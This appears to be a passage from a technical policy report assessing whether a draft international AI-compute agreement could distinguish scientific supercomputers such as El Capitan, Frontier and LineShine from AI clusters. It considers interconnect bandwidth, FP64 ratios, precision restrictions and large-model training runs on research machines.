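A rule on traffic between nodes also misses the fastest links, which are inside the nodes. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) reports that each pair of chips in an El Capitan node can exchange 128 GB/s, or about 1,000 Gbit/s, in each direction. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NVLink gives each H100-generation chip 3,600 Gbit/s. Manufacturers have extended such links from one server to a whole cabinet, so the rule must specify whether the cabinet counts as one node or as eighteen.

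### Applying the 25, 100 and 300 Gbit/s lines

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips in the same place as a networked cluster, so none of these measurements affects the result. The draft would still cover Frontier's 37,632 GPUs if Oak Ridge unplugged every network cable in the machine.

The 25 Gbit/s condition also covers more systems than it appears to, because the draft adds up the bandwidth between all the servers. Frontier's nodes together have about 7.5 million Gbit/s, roughly 300,000 times the threshold. A few dozen servers with ordinary 1 Gbit/s office connections could exceed it too. The condition matters mainly for chips at different sites. Three universities with eight H100s each would stay outside the definition if they worked separately and had slow connections to each other. But if they split one project, they would probably come under it, because the draft also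 covers chips networked to run workloads together.

Under the American texts, a slow network would have exempted a machine. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule as applying to machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of other machines links them. The wording doesn't specify which bandwidth to measure, and on Frontier at least three figures could apply. Each node's links carry 200 Gbit/s apiece and 800 Gbit/s in total. The nodes also form groups of 128, and Lockwood calculates that the links into a group's switches have 1.75 times the capacity of those leading to other groups, which leaves each node about 460 Gbit/s for traffic outside its group.

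Two of these readings put Frontier above 300 Gbit/s, and the single-link reading puts it below. Only under the single-link reading does a published threshold separate the machines in the table from H100 servers, whose links carry 400 Gbit/s. The separation wouldn't last. *The HPE Slingshot 400 Expedition* (2025) presents the successor to the network in Frontier and El Capitan, with 400 Gbit/s ports that owners can split into two links of 200 or four of 100. An AI company with suitable equipment could also split its links to get under the threshold and keep its total bandwidth. Some scientific machines already exceed the threshold. China's CNIS, an exascale system on which researchers train models of atomic forces, has four 400 Gbit/s links per node, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026).

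In any case, the computing threshold would have kept El Capitan out of the proposed American rule, which counted operations "without sparsity".

All three lines would also become outdated as interconnects get faster. OLCF's *Frontier's Architecture* gives per-node bandwidths of 6.4 GB/s for Titan and 25 GB/s for Summit, the two Oak Ridge machines before Frontier. That is 51 Gbit/s for Titan and 200 for Summit, compared with 800 for Frontier, so Titan would have missed the 100 Gbit/s line and Summit the 300 Gbit/s line. BlueGene/L, the world's fastest computer in the mid-2000s, would have missed all three. The port speeds in *The BlueGene/L Supercomputer*, by Bhanot, Chen and colleagues, imply 16.8 Gbit/s per node. Yet BlueGene/L had over 900 times as much bandwidth per FP64 operation as El Capitan.

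An agreement that covers only clusters above a minimum interconnect bandwidth does exclude some scientific computing. Particle physicists sort through collision records on grids of computers at many institutions, and each job needs its own data but nothing from the other jobs. Batch farms for drug screening or image processing work the same way and can use cheap Ethernet. A threshold of 100 Gbit/s per node would not cover such farms, however large they grew.

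The same condition would exclude much AI work. A model that fits on a few servers can answer users' requests with little outside traffic, because the questions and answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B needs about 85 kilobytes per second for this, 1.5 million times less than for training. A slow network is therefore poor evidence that a cluster does no AI work.

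### Capping the bandwidth

An agreement could also restrict training by limiting network bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing AI clusters into pods of 128 H100s and throttling only the links between pods, so that trained models can still run but training across pods becomes impractically slow. Their illustrative limit is 1 Mbit/s in each direction. Loading a large model at that speed would take about 75 days, so they would allow short periods of full bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours.

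On a supercomputer, this cap would stop every large simulation. El Capitan would become 360 separate pods of 32 nodes, each with a theoretical FP64 peak of about 8 petaflop/s. If every node held the block of a billion points described above, the outer faces of one pod would contain about 480 MB per variable, and sending this at 1 Mbit/s would take over an hour. A detailed model of the atmosphere advances by much less than an hour of simulated time per step, so it would run slower than the real weather. Groups that run hundreds of small, independent simulations don't need an exascale machine and could continue almost unaffected.

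A milder cap would spread the harm unevenly. If a program spends a fraction f of its time moving data at full speed, and the cap divides the bandwidth by k, then

slowdown = (1 − f) + k × f

provided that bandwidth, rather than latency, determines the transfer time and that none of it overlaps with computing. Going from 800 to 25 Gbit/s makes k = 32. A program that spends 1% of its time on transfers would take 1.3 times as long. At 10%, which is plausible for a climate model spread thinly over many nodes, it would take about four times as long, and at 50% over sixteen times. Turbulence codes that transpose their data would be near the upper end of this range.

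Published scaling studies support such estimates only indirectly, because they vary the number of nodes and leave the network at full speed. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on 18,432 LineShine nodes and reported a weak-scaling efficiency of 91%, meaning the run time grew only slightly as they enlarged the model and the machine together. This shows that the network kept up, but not how much bandwidth the simulation could spare. The messages averaged only 357 bytes, whereas networks reach full speed with packets of several kilobytes, so the team had to bundle messages to use the links efficiently. For this program, limiting bandwidth might matter less than delaying every message.

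AI developers have more room to adapt to slow interconnects than climate scientists. In DiLoCo, a training method, replicas of a model train separately for many steps and exchange their changes occasionally. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments with 500 steps between exchanges for a model of 150 million parameters, and 125 steps for one of 1.1 billion, with a small loss of quality. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart assume that each approach could reduce the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 and that the two could be combined, which would lower the requirement for Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s per replica. A 25 Gbit/s link carries about 240 times that.

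Those experiments used far smaller models than Llama, and the researchers themselves describe multiplying the savings as a rough estimate. But the first factor alone would change the worked example considerably. If replicas of the 70-billion-parameter model exchanged data every hundred steps, the 90 seconds at 25 Gbit/s would average out to 0.9 seconds per step. A weather model cannot run for a hundred steps without data from neighbouring blocks, because errors would spread inwards from the edges of each block. A cap low enough to stop this kind of training would therefore stop most large simulations first.

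### The American chip rule of 2022

The United States has already tried a bandwidth criterion, although it applied to chips rather than clusters. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and whose connections to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

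Within weeks NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, also with links of 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s on the H100. In October 2023 the bureau removed the bandwidth condition and based the controls on TPP and on performance relative to chip area, which brought both chips under the rule. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that less data crossed the slower links.

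Using the 600 GB/s threshold to identify AI hardware would also have included scientific supercomputers. Each chip in El Capitan has 128 GB/s in each direction to each of its three neighbours and 50 GB/s in each direction towards the network, for a total of 868 GB/s.

The incentive would be similar under an agreement that exempted clusters with slow interconnects. An AI developer could give up some bandwidth, adapt its training method and escape coverage with a moderate loss of efficiency. A laboratory that runs turbulence or climate codes could hardly do the same, because the physics determines how often its nodes must exchange data. An exemption meant to protect scientific machines would mostly benefit AI clusters.

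### Topology, latency and traffic

Testing a network's layout, or topology, instead of its speed would not cleanly separate scientific machines from AI clusters, because both use fat trees. A fat tree has layers of switches, with enough capacity in the upper layers for distant nodes to exchange data almost as fast as neighbours. LineShine uses this layout, as AI clusters commonly do. Frontier and El Capitan use a dragonfly, in which nodes form tightly connected groups and a few links join each group to every other. JUPITER combines the two, with a fat tree inside each of 27 groups. HPE sells its new Slingshot network as either a dragonfly or a fat tree, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Facts about Frontier* describes the existing version as designed for both HPC and artificial intelligence.

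Older scientific supercomputers had more distinctive interconnects. BlueGene/L connected each node to six neighbours in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and had a separate tree network for global operations, as *QCD on the BlueGene/L Supercomputer* explains. The torus suits simulations of physical space very well, but Google uses a three-dimensional torus for several generations of its AI chips, so even this layout no longer distinguishes scientific machines from AI clusters.

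Scientific programs depend somewhat more on low latency than AI training does. A global sum over El Capitan's 11,520 nodes takes about fourteen rounds of messages if the nodes combine their numbers in pairs, and a solver may repeat it thousands of times. Adding ten microseconds per message would slow such a program badly but make no noticeable difference to a gradient exchange that takes seconds. An agreement could therefore cap bandwidth without restricting latency, which would spare programs that send many small messages. Low latency wouldn't prove scientific use, however, because anyone can buy the same equipment. LineShine's latency is 1.07 microseconds for a single hop, and *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) reports about 1.2 microseconds for a German university machine with the InfiniBand network that many AI clusters also use.

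Traffic patterns distinguish scientific computing from AI better than any specification does. AI training repeats an exchange of nearly constant size at every step, whereas a boundary exchange follows the geometry of the simulated object, and the brain simulation on LineShine scatters tiny messages to thousands of recipients. Some workloads are hard to tell apart, because a transpose sends data from every node to every other, and so do AI models that route each word to one of many specialised subnetworks. Supercomputers also mix traffic. A single 200 Gbit/s link on Aurora can carry program messages, synchronisation signals and storage data at once, according to *Aurora* (2025).

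Even a perfect traffic classifier could detect AI training but not its purpose. Researchers use LineShine and CNIS to train models of atomic forces for chemistry and materials science, and the classifier would correctly label this work as AI training. Inspectors could also see the traffic pattern only while a job ran, and the next job might look entirely different. The pattern could therefore be evidence of how a machine was used, but not a rule for deciding in advance which machines to cover.

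## Whether chip type or number format can mark a scientific machine

Inspectors can examine a machine's chips, unlike its traffic, before it runs any jobs. The case for using chips as a test is that scientific computing has long depended on FP64, as cloud4scieng's *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026) notes, and AI training hardly uses it. FP64 circuits take up chip space that designers could use for AI arithmetic, so presumably buyers pay for many of them only if they plan to run simulations. On this argument, a chip that is fast in FP64 relative to FP16 marks a scientific machine, and an agreement could exempt machines built from such chips.

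### Ratios of FP16 to FP64

The table gives nominal peak speeds in teraflop/s, without sparsity, and uses each chip's fastest FP64 mode. The last column is the ratio of FP16 speed to FP64 speed, so a low number should indicate a scientific chip. NVIDIA publishes the Blackwell figures for boards of eight chips, and the LX2 figures come from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026).

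| Processor | Where used | FP64 | FP16 | FP16 per FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX | Fugaku | 3.4 | 14 | 4 |
| LX2 | LineShine | 60 | 241 | 4 |
| AMD MI250X | Frontier | 96 | 383 | 4 |
| AMD MI300A | El Capitan | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| CNIS accelerator | CNIS, China | 33 | 470 | 14 |
| NVIDIA H100 | AI data centres; JUPITER, as part of the GH200 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | AI data centres | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
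| AMD MI455X | AI data centres | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | AI data centres | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| AMD MI430X | Discovery, Oak Ridge (planned) | 288 | not in launch announcement | unknown |

The order is roughly what the argument predicts, but no cut-off can separate JUPITER from H100 data centres, because its chips contain the same GPU. A cut-off of 10 would classify Fugaku, LineShine, Frontier and El Capitan as scientific and put JUPITER and CNIS with the AI clusters. A cut-off of 20 would classify all six as scientific, but also every H100 data centre.

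The result also depends on which circuits negotiators count. Most of these chips can do FP64 arithmetic in ordinary units or, faster, in matrix units, which multiply blocks of numbers. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), which uses the LX2 for plasma simulation, puts the chip's matrix units at about four times the FP64 speed of its ordinary ones. If negotiators counted only the ordinary units for FP64, the LX2's ratio would rise from 4 to 16 and the MI300A's from 8 to 16, while the H100's would be 29. LineShine and El Capitan would then look about as scientific as JUPITER does in the table.

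Measured speeds are no more consistent. In TOP500's June results, Frontier runs the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP 8.4 times as fast as Linpack. The ratio is 6.2 for LUMI, a Finnish machine with the same accelerators, and 7.9 for JUPITER, which by this measure is slightly more scientific than Frontier. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine with NVIDIA H200s, has two results, with ratios of 16.4 and 8.3.

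Even a well-measured ratio doesn't measure how much AI work a chip can do. An MI300A has the FP16 speed of an H100 and nearly twice its FP64 speed. An exemption based on the ratio would free El Capitan's 44,000 H100-equivalents from supervision because the machine is also fast at FP64 calculations. It would also give manufacturers a reason to add FP64 circuits to AI chips, much as the American bandwidth rule gave NVIDIA a reason to slow the links on the A800.

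### Diverging chip lines

The ratio may become more informative as manufacturers stop serving both markets with one chip. AMD's MI355X was still a hybrid, with 78.6 teraflop/s in FP64, according to heise online's *Back to basics*. AMD's 2026 generation has separate chips. The company lists the MI455X, for AI data centres, at 5 teraflop/s in FP64, while the MI430X reaches 288. NVIDIA similarly cut FP64 speed by about 97% between the B200 and the B300, within one generation, while keeping FP16 speed the same.

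If this lasts, a ratio above 1,000 will be good evidence that a manufacturer designed a chip for AI, but a low ratio will still be poor evidence that the owner uses it for science. AMD (2026) markets the MI430X for "sovereign AI and HPC" and says in its product announcement that scientific computing and AI training can coexist on it. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* notes that the FP64 speed was the only performance figure in AMD's press release for the new generation. If the MI430X matched the MI455X in FP16, its ratio would be 17, close to an H100's, and each chip would count as five H100-equivalents. Discovery and two European machines, Alice Recoque and Herder, are due to use the MI430X, which is due to start shipping in early 2027.

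### Simulation on AI chips

Mathematicians have found ways to get FP64 accuracy from circuits that handle only short numbers. The best known is the Ozaki scheme. Its original version cuts each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices in pairs and adds up the products, much like long multiplication on paper. A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders. To multiply 17 by 23, one can divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep only the remainders, which are 3, 1 and 8 for 17 and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying these in pairs and dividing the results by 7, 8 and 9 respectively leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4. The only whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 with those remainders is 391, the correct product. A real program does this for whole matrices, with more and larger divisors, and the remainders are small enough for low-precision units to multiply exactly.

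According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026), emulating one FP64 multiplication with r divisors takes 3r + 1 FP8 multiplications. The paper's results correspond to twelve divisors, or 37 multiplications. The B300 performs 5,000 teraflop/s in FP8, so its ceiling for emulated FP64 is 5,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 135 teraflop/s, over a hundred times its native FP64 speed. For Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell, the ceiling is 473 teraflop/s.

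Both ceilings come from a model. NVIDIA's figure for emulated matrix multiplication on Rubin is about 200 teraflop/s, 42% of the ceiling. Matsuoka suspects that converting the numbers into remainders causes the gap. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a companion paper, predicts that emulation will be faster than native FP64 on Blackwell Ultra even for matrices with only a few dozen rows, but it labels its rates as projections, not measurements.

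*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the method works. It tested FP8 matrix units and integer arithmetic in place of FP64 on an RTX 5060 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The FP8 version was competitive with an FP16 version on hardware that runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16. However, the method matches FP64 accuracy only under certain conditions. Matsuoka's design sends rows with out-of-range values back to native FP64 units and has a weaker guarantee for long sums. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the method to 4-bit units.

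Matrix multiplication is only part of simulation, and Matsuoka once told The Next Platform that few programs that compute physics directly use dense linear algebra. His 2026 paper argues that most other calculations can be recast as matrix work, but it concedes some exceptions. For now, native FP64 is better for multiplying a matrix of mostly zeros by a single vector. Many turbulence codes rely on the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which would take 63–87 milliseconds with emulation on a B300 for a grid of 1,024 points per side, although the chip's memory could support a time of 12.9 milliseconds. Emulation would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the B300's native FP64.

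Some programs run adequately on an AI chip without emulation. Matsuoka gives the example of a simple grid update that performs half an operation per byte of data. Nvidia's B300 AI chip has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, enough for 4 teraflop/s, but its FP64 units limit it to about 1.3 teraflop/s. LineShine's processor, the LX2, has 4 terabytes per second and could reach 2 teraflop/s if the data fitted in its fast memory. The B300 would thus run this calculation at about two-thirds of the LX2's speed, although the LX2's FP64 peak is 48 times as high.

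Both sides of this debate have a stake in its outcome. Matsuoka directs RIKEN's computing centre, which has chosen NVIDIA GPUs for Fugaku's successor, while AMD (2026), which calls FP64 "foundational for scientific discovery", sells the alternative. But adoption of emulation has begun. NVIDIA added it to cuBLAS, its standard linear algebra library, in October 2025, and the US government's Genesis Mission for AI in science has named it as a fallback for FP64 accuracy on AI hardware.

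A laboratory that followed this path would use chips with a ratio above 1,000 for climate or weapons simulation, and the ratio test would classify its machine as an AI cluster. The test would also have to exclude emulated speeds, because Rubin's ratio is about 120 with its native 33 teraflop/s but only 20 with NVIDIA's emulated figure.

### Are the CPUs in Fugaku and LineShine AI chips?

A definition based on features rather than a ratio is also difficult to apply to processors without a separate accelerator. Pilz and colleagues start from an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware. For a chip outside it, they check for support for formats such as FP16 or INT8 (8-bit integers), dedicated matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, and use in training a model on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

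Fugaku's A64FX meets the conditions on formats and memory but not the one on matrix units. It runs FP16 at four times its FP64 speed, according to *Mixed precision solvers with half-precision floating point numbers for Lattice QCD* (2026), but does so in ordinary vector units. LineShine's LX2 meets all three hardware conditions. Each of its 304 cores has access to matrix units that handle FP64, FP16 and INT8. Dongarra describes software that uses these units both for physical grids and for attention, the central operation in language models. Tom's Hardware judges the design heavily optimised for AI and matrix work, although it is a CPU.

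Under the condition about notable models, a chip could become an AI chip without any change to its hardware, once someone published a sufficiently prominent model built with it. An owner could avoid this by keeping its models secret. The condition is reasonable for a research database, but a treaty could hardly rely on it.

Scher and colleagues suggest that monitors of chip factories could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix units. LineShine's processor, the LX2, has matrix units but only 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The MI430X, which AMD sells for simulation, has 432 GB, as much as the MI455X. A test of memory size would therefore miss the LX2 and flag the MI430X.

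For clusters, the MIRI draft avoids most of these disputes because it counts the total capacity of any hardware that an owner can repurpose for AI. At the LX2's FP16 rate, LineShine has about 11,000 H100-equivalents, which matches the earlier estimate. At the INT8 rate of 960 trillion operations per second, the LX2's TPP doubles and LineShine's total rises to about 22,000. INT8 is mainly useful for running trained models, so the higher figure probably overstates what LineShine could train.

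The drawback of counting every repurposable processor is that the limit would cover many more machines. About 1,170 of Fugaku's 158,976 processors would exceed the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, and a data centre full of ordinary web servers might too. Negotiators could raise the limit for CPU-only machines, but they would need a separate rule for the LX2, whose matrix units give it about a quarter of an H100's FP16 speed.

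### Switching off the low-precision formats

Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let the agreement's technical body limit the number formats that chips may use, so that inspectors can tell AI work from other computing. The draft doesn't specify how. The obvious way is to disable FP16 and shorter formats on scientific machines and leave FP64, perhaps with FP32, for simulation.

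Restricting a machine to FP64 would slow AI training but not prevent it, because neural networks also run in FP64. El Capitan would lose about seven-eighths of its speed using its FP64 matrix units, and LineShine would lose three-quarters. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s run at half their peak speed. At the same utilisation in FP64, El Capitan would still perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for permitted training, in about four days, and LineShine would take between eight and nine. On machines of this size, a precision restriction could supplement monitoring but not replace it.

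Restricting short number formats would do considerable harm to science. A mixed-precision solver first solves its equations roughly in a short format, then computes the remaining error in FP64, solves for a correction and repeats this until the error is small enough. Physicists are testing FP16 for such solvers in lattice QCD, the simulation of quarks. Without short formats, a program that gains as much from them as the HPL-MxP benchmark does would run 9.6 times slower on El Capitan and 4.5 times slower on Fugaku, though most programs gain less. A turbulence simulation on LineShine stores its data in FP32 and uses FP64 for the critical steps, so it could continue if FP32 were still allowed.

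Climate models that contain neural networks would be harder to protect. Dongarra reports that in a one-kilometre global simulation on LineShine, AI components that replace some of the detailed physics cut the computing needed by 62%. These components could run in longer number formats, but more slowly.

A laboratory that had moved to AI chips would fare worst. On a B300, the restriction would disable the FP8 units that emulate FP64, cutting the modelled FP64 ceiling from 135 teraflop/s to the native 1.25. This would stop most of the simulation work that the measure was intended to leave alone.

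How easily an owner could undo the restriction depends on how the parties impose it. A setting in the chip's control software would be easy to install and probably easy for a skilled owner to remove. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass the security of current chips, so until better mechanisms exist, they would require chips to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. They cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that retrofitting existing chips would take one or two years.

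Permanently removing the low-precision circuits would give inspectors more confidence, but it is practical only where they are separate from the FP64 circuits. The A64FX runs FP16 and FP64 in the same vector units. In the LX2, the matrix units that accelerate AI are also needed to reach the full FP64 peak, so if they were destroyed, LineShine would lose about three-quarters of the FP64 speed Shenzhen built it for.

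## How much AI training scientific machines can do and already do

Even in FP64, El Capitan would exceed the MIRI draft's limit on permitted training in about four days. If it could use its low-precision circuits, it would take less than a day. Research institutes have already used a much smaller machine to train a language model well above that limit.

### Time to reach a threshold

How long a training run takes depends on its size and on the speed the machine actually achieves:

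time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved)

El Capitan's 44,500 chips, at 981 teraflop/s each in dense FP16, have a combined peak of 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If training achieved 35% of this, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 10^22 ÷ (1.53 × 10^19) ≈ 650 seconds, or 11 minutes. Frontier's peak is about a third as high, at 1.47 × 10^19. The table's first two columns use the MIRI draft's thresholds for monitoring and prohibition, and the third uses the amount of training compute above which the 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model.

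| Machine and share of peak | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 35% | 11 minutes | 18 hours | 76 days |
| El Capitan, 20% | 19 minutes | 32 hours | 133 days |
| Frontier, 35% | 32 minutes | 54 hours | 225 days |
| Frontier, 20% | 57 minutes | 94 hours | 13 months |

The 35% figure comes from tests on a small part of Frontier. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) measured 38% of peak for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36% for one with 175 billion and 32% for one with a trillion. For a whole machine, 35% is optimistic, because efficiency usually falls as a job spreads over more chips and the figure excludes time lost to crashes and restarts. The rows at 20% are closer to what long runs on research machines have achieved. All four rows assume that the laboratory gives the entire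 machine to one job.

Even with a generous allowance for these problems, the machines could reach the lower thresholds in hours or days. A laboratory's training efficiency makes much difference only at 10^26 FLOP.

### Speed tests

Much of the published AI work on the largest research machines consists of speed tests, in which a team trains a model only long enough to measure the rate. Dash and colleagues state that they did not aim to finish training their models. Their trillion-parameter test used 1,536 of Frontier's MI250X cards, about 4% of the machine. (Each card contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs, so papers on Frontier often report twice as many GPUs as there are cards.) They estimate that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This would take about 20 years at the speed of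 the test, or ten months on all of Frontier at the same efficiency.

Later tests used far more of the machine. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), Singh, Singhania and colleagues ran their training software, AxoNN, on 16,384 Frontier cards with a 320-billion-parameter model and reached 1.38 exaflop/s, 22% of peak. On 6,144 chips of the Swiss machine Alps, a 60-billion-parameter model ran at 1.42 exaflop/s, 23% of peak. The paper lists earlier results of 55% for a company system with 12,288 NVIDIA A100s and 45% for a Google test on over 50,000 of its own chips. AxoNN reached 49% on 4,096 A100s of Perlmutter, a smaller American research machine, so scientific machines can train efficiently too. The lower figures on Frontier and Alps probably reflect the size of the jobs and software not yet fully tuned for those chips.

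Climate and weather researchers have run tests of similar size. *ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scaled a 113-billion-parameter model of the Earth system to about two-thirds of Frontier and reported up to 1.6 exaflop/s. Its successor, *ORBIT-2* (2025), which turns coarse climate projections into detailed ones, ran on up to 16,384 cards. The fastest of these tests was on Aurora, where *AERIS* (2025) trained an 80-billion-parameter weather model. It reached 10.21 exaflop/s on 10,080 nodes, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues, 2026). That is close to Aurora's score on the HPL-MxP benchmark. A run that held this speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 27 hours.

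A speed test shows that the hardware and software work together at a given scale, but not that a team could keep a training job running for months. Completed models are better evidence of that.

### Models trained to completion

Finnish researchers were among the first to train large language models on a European public machine. *FinGPT* (2023) reports training Finnish-language models on up to 192 nodes of LUMI, each with four MI250X cards. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) reports training a 34-billion-parameter model on 128 nodes. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Poro's training used more than the 700 billion tokens usually considered optimal for its size, so it took at least 6 × 34 billion × 700 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, fourteen times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

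The largest completed run on a scientific machine in these papers trained Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the main run took roughly three months and over six million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at a time. On average, the run occupied about a quarter of the Alps supercomputer, which has 10,752 GPUs according to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025). Six million GPU-hours are 6.4% of what Alps could supply in a year.

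A national research centre used a small part of its annual capacity to train a model more than six times over the draft's prohibition line. A smaller run on France's Jean Zay supercomputer trained the seven-billion-parameter model Lucie in 574,564 GPU-hours, or roughly 5% of the yearly budget of the machine's H100 partition, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). In 5% of a year, about 18 days, El Capitan could perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% of peak.

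The table adds three runs from 2026. Where it gives a share of peak, the figure does not account for losses from interruptions.

| Model | Machine | Chips | Parameters | Share of peak | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B (2024) | LUMI | 512 MI250X | 34 billion | not published in comparable form | over 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Apertus (2025) | Alps | up to 4,096 GH200 | 70 billion | 30% | 6.3 × 10^24 |
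| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Alps | 2,048 GH200 | 70 billion | 20–33% | 1.1 × 10^24 added |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | Aurora | 1,536 Intel GPUs | 7 billion | not published in comparable form | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| BEAST (2026) | JUPITER | 1,536 GH200 | 0.7 billion | 5% | 7 × 10^22 |

Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus, adding images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the speed and token count of each phase, which imply that the 70-billion-parameter version took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on top of the original. An agreement would have to specify whether the count for continued training starts from zero or includes the earlier total. Starting from zero would put this run only slightly above the prohibition line, while including the earlier total would put it at over seven times the line.

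Intel engineers trained the Aurora models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained Mula-7B-A1B on four trillion tokens. The model activates only about one billion of its parameters for each token, which keeps the compute low. They also trained a model with 220 billion parameters, ten billion of them active, but stopped at 100 billion tokens. That run used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the monitoring threshold, although the model is far larger than Apertus. They spread this model over nearly a tenth of Aurora with about 90% scaling efficiency, so the run was not cut short by a lack of usable hardware.

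Kieckhefen and colleagues trained BEAST, a weather model, on 384 of JUPITER's nodes for nearly a million steps at a sustained 70 petaflop/s. By their timings, this took 11.6 days. They also tested a larger version, with 2.4 billion parameters, on 20,480 chips, most of the machine, and reached 3.96 exaflop/s. Training that version at that speed for 11.6 days would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and exceeded the draft's general limit.

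Much less public information is available about El Capitan. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes simulations that had exclusive use of the whole machine for six hours before Lawrence Livermore switched it to classified use. Training at 35% of peak for those six hours would have amounted to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders can't tell from publications how much AI training the laboratory has done on the machine since.

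### What slows training down

The Apertus papers describe frequent interruptions to training on Alps, which serves many scientific groups. During the training of Apertus 1.5, one unrelated project needed the entire machine for about two weeks, so Xu and colleagues could continue only at night and at weekends. Schedulers also end jobs after a fixed time, so the Apertus team wrote scripts that save a checkpoint of the model's state shortly before the limit and resume from it in the next job. The three main phases of the 70-billion-parameter run were split into 101 segments averaging about seven hours each. Start-up, saving and loading, and stalls before failures made the effective speed about 30% lower than the measured speed.

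Neighbouring jobs slow a training job even after it has started. Coles and colleagues found that unrelated work on the shared file system was the main remaining cause of variation in their training speed, and they moved the training data to faster solid-state storage. Network contention can have a similar effect. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) reproduced the communication of AI training on up to 2,400 GPUs, with pauses in place of the arithmetic. They warn that tests on an otherwise quiet machine can give a misleading picture of how it performs in normal service.

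Software is a bigger obstacle on machines without NVIDIA chips, because most training programs are written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Dash and colleagues had to convert CUDA code for Frontier's AMD processors and compile some components in advance, because compiling them during the run, as is usual, failed. The Poro team needed similarly converted code on LUMI. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues wrote their own training library for Intel's GPUs and improved performance by up to a factor of 1.71 with custom code and a better division of the work.

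The Swiss centre had failures even with NVIDIA chips. A Linux kernel fault that developers had first reported in 2022 kept crashing nodes during long jobs. The operating system filled GPU memory with cached files that it couldn't reliably remove. Because of a defective compiler library, large jobs would almost certainly fail to start. Data downloads for Apertus 1.5 also contacted some blacklisted websites, so internet providers blocked an address that other Alps users shared.

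None of these problems looks permanent. After the repairs, the original Apertus run reached about 80% scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. When training later slowed tenfold during the Apertus 1.5 campaign, engineers found the cause sooner because they had seen a similar problem before. The published fixes to drivers and network software also help other centres, so a laboratory starting today with the same chips would probably lose less time than the Swiss did in 2025.

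The centre can also change how much of Alps is available for AI. It divides the machine into logical platforms for simulation, weather forecasting and machine learning, and staff move nodes between them by changing labels and reconfiguring the software. They did so during the Apertus run to meet release deadlines. A declaration that a partition is for climate science would therefore describe its settings at the time, which operators can change without moving hardware.

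### From simulation centres to AI centres

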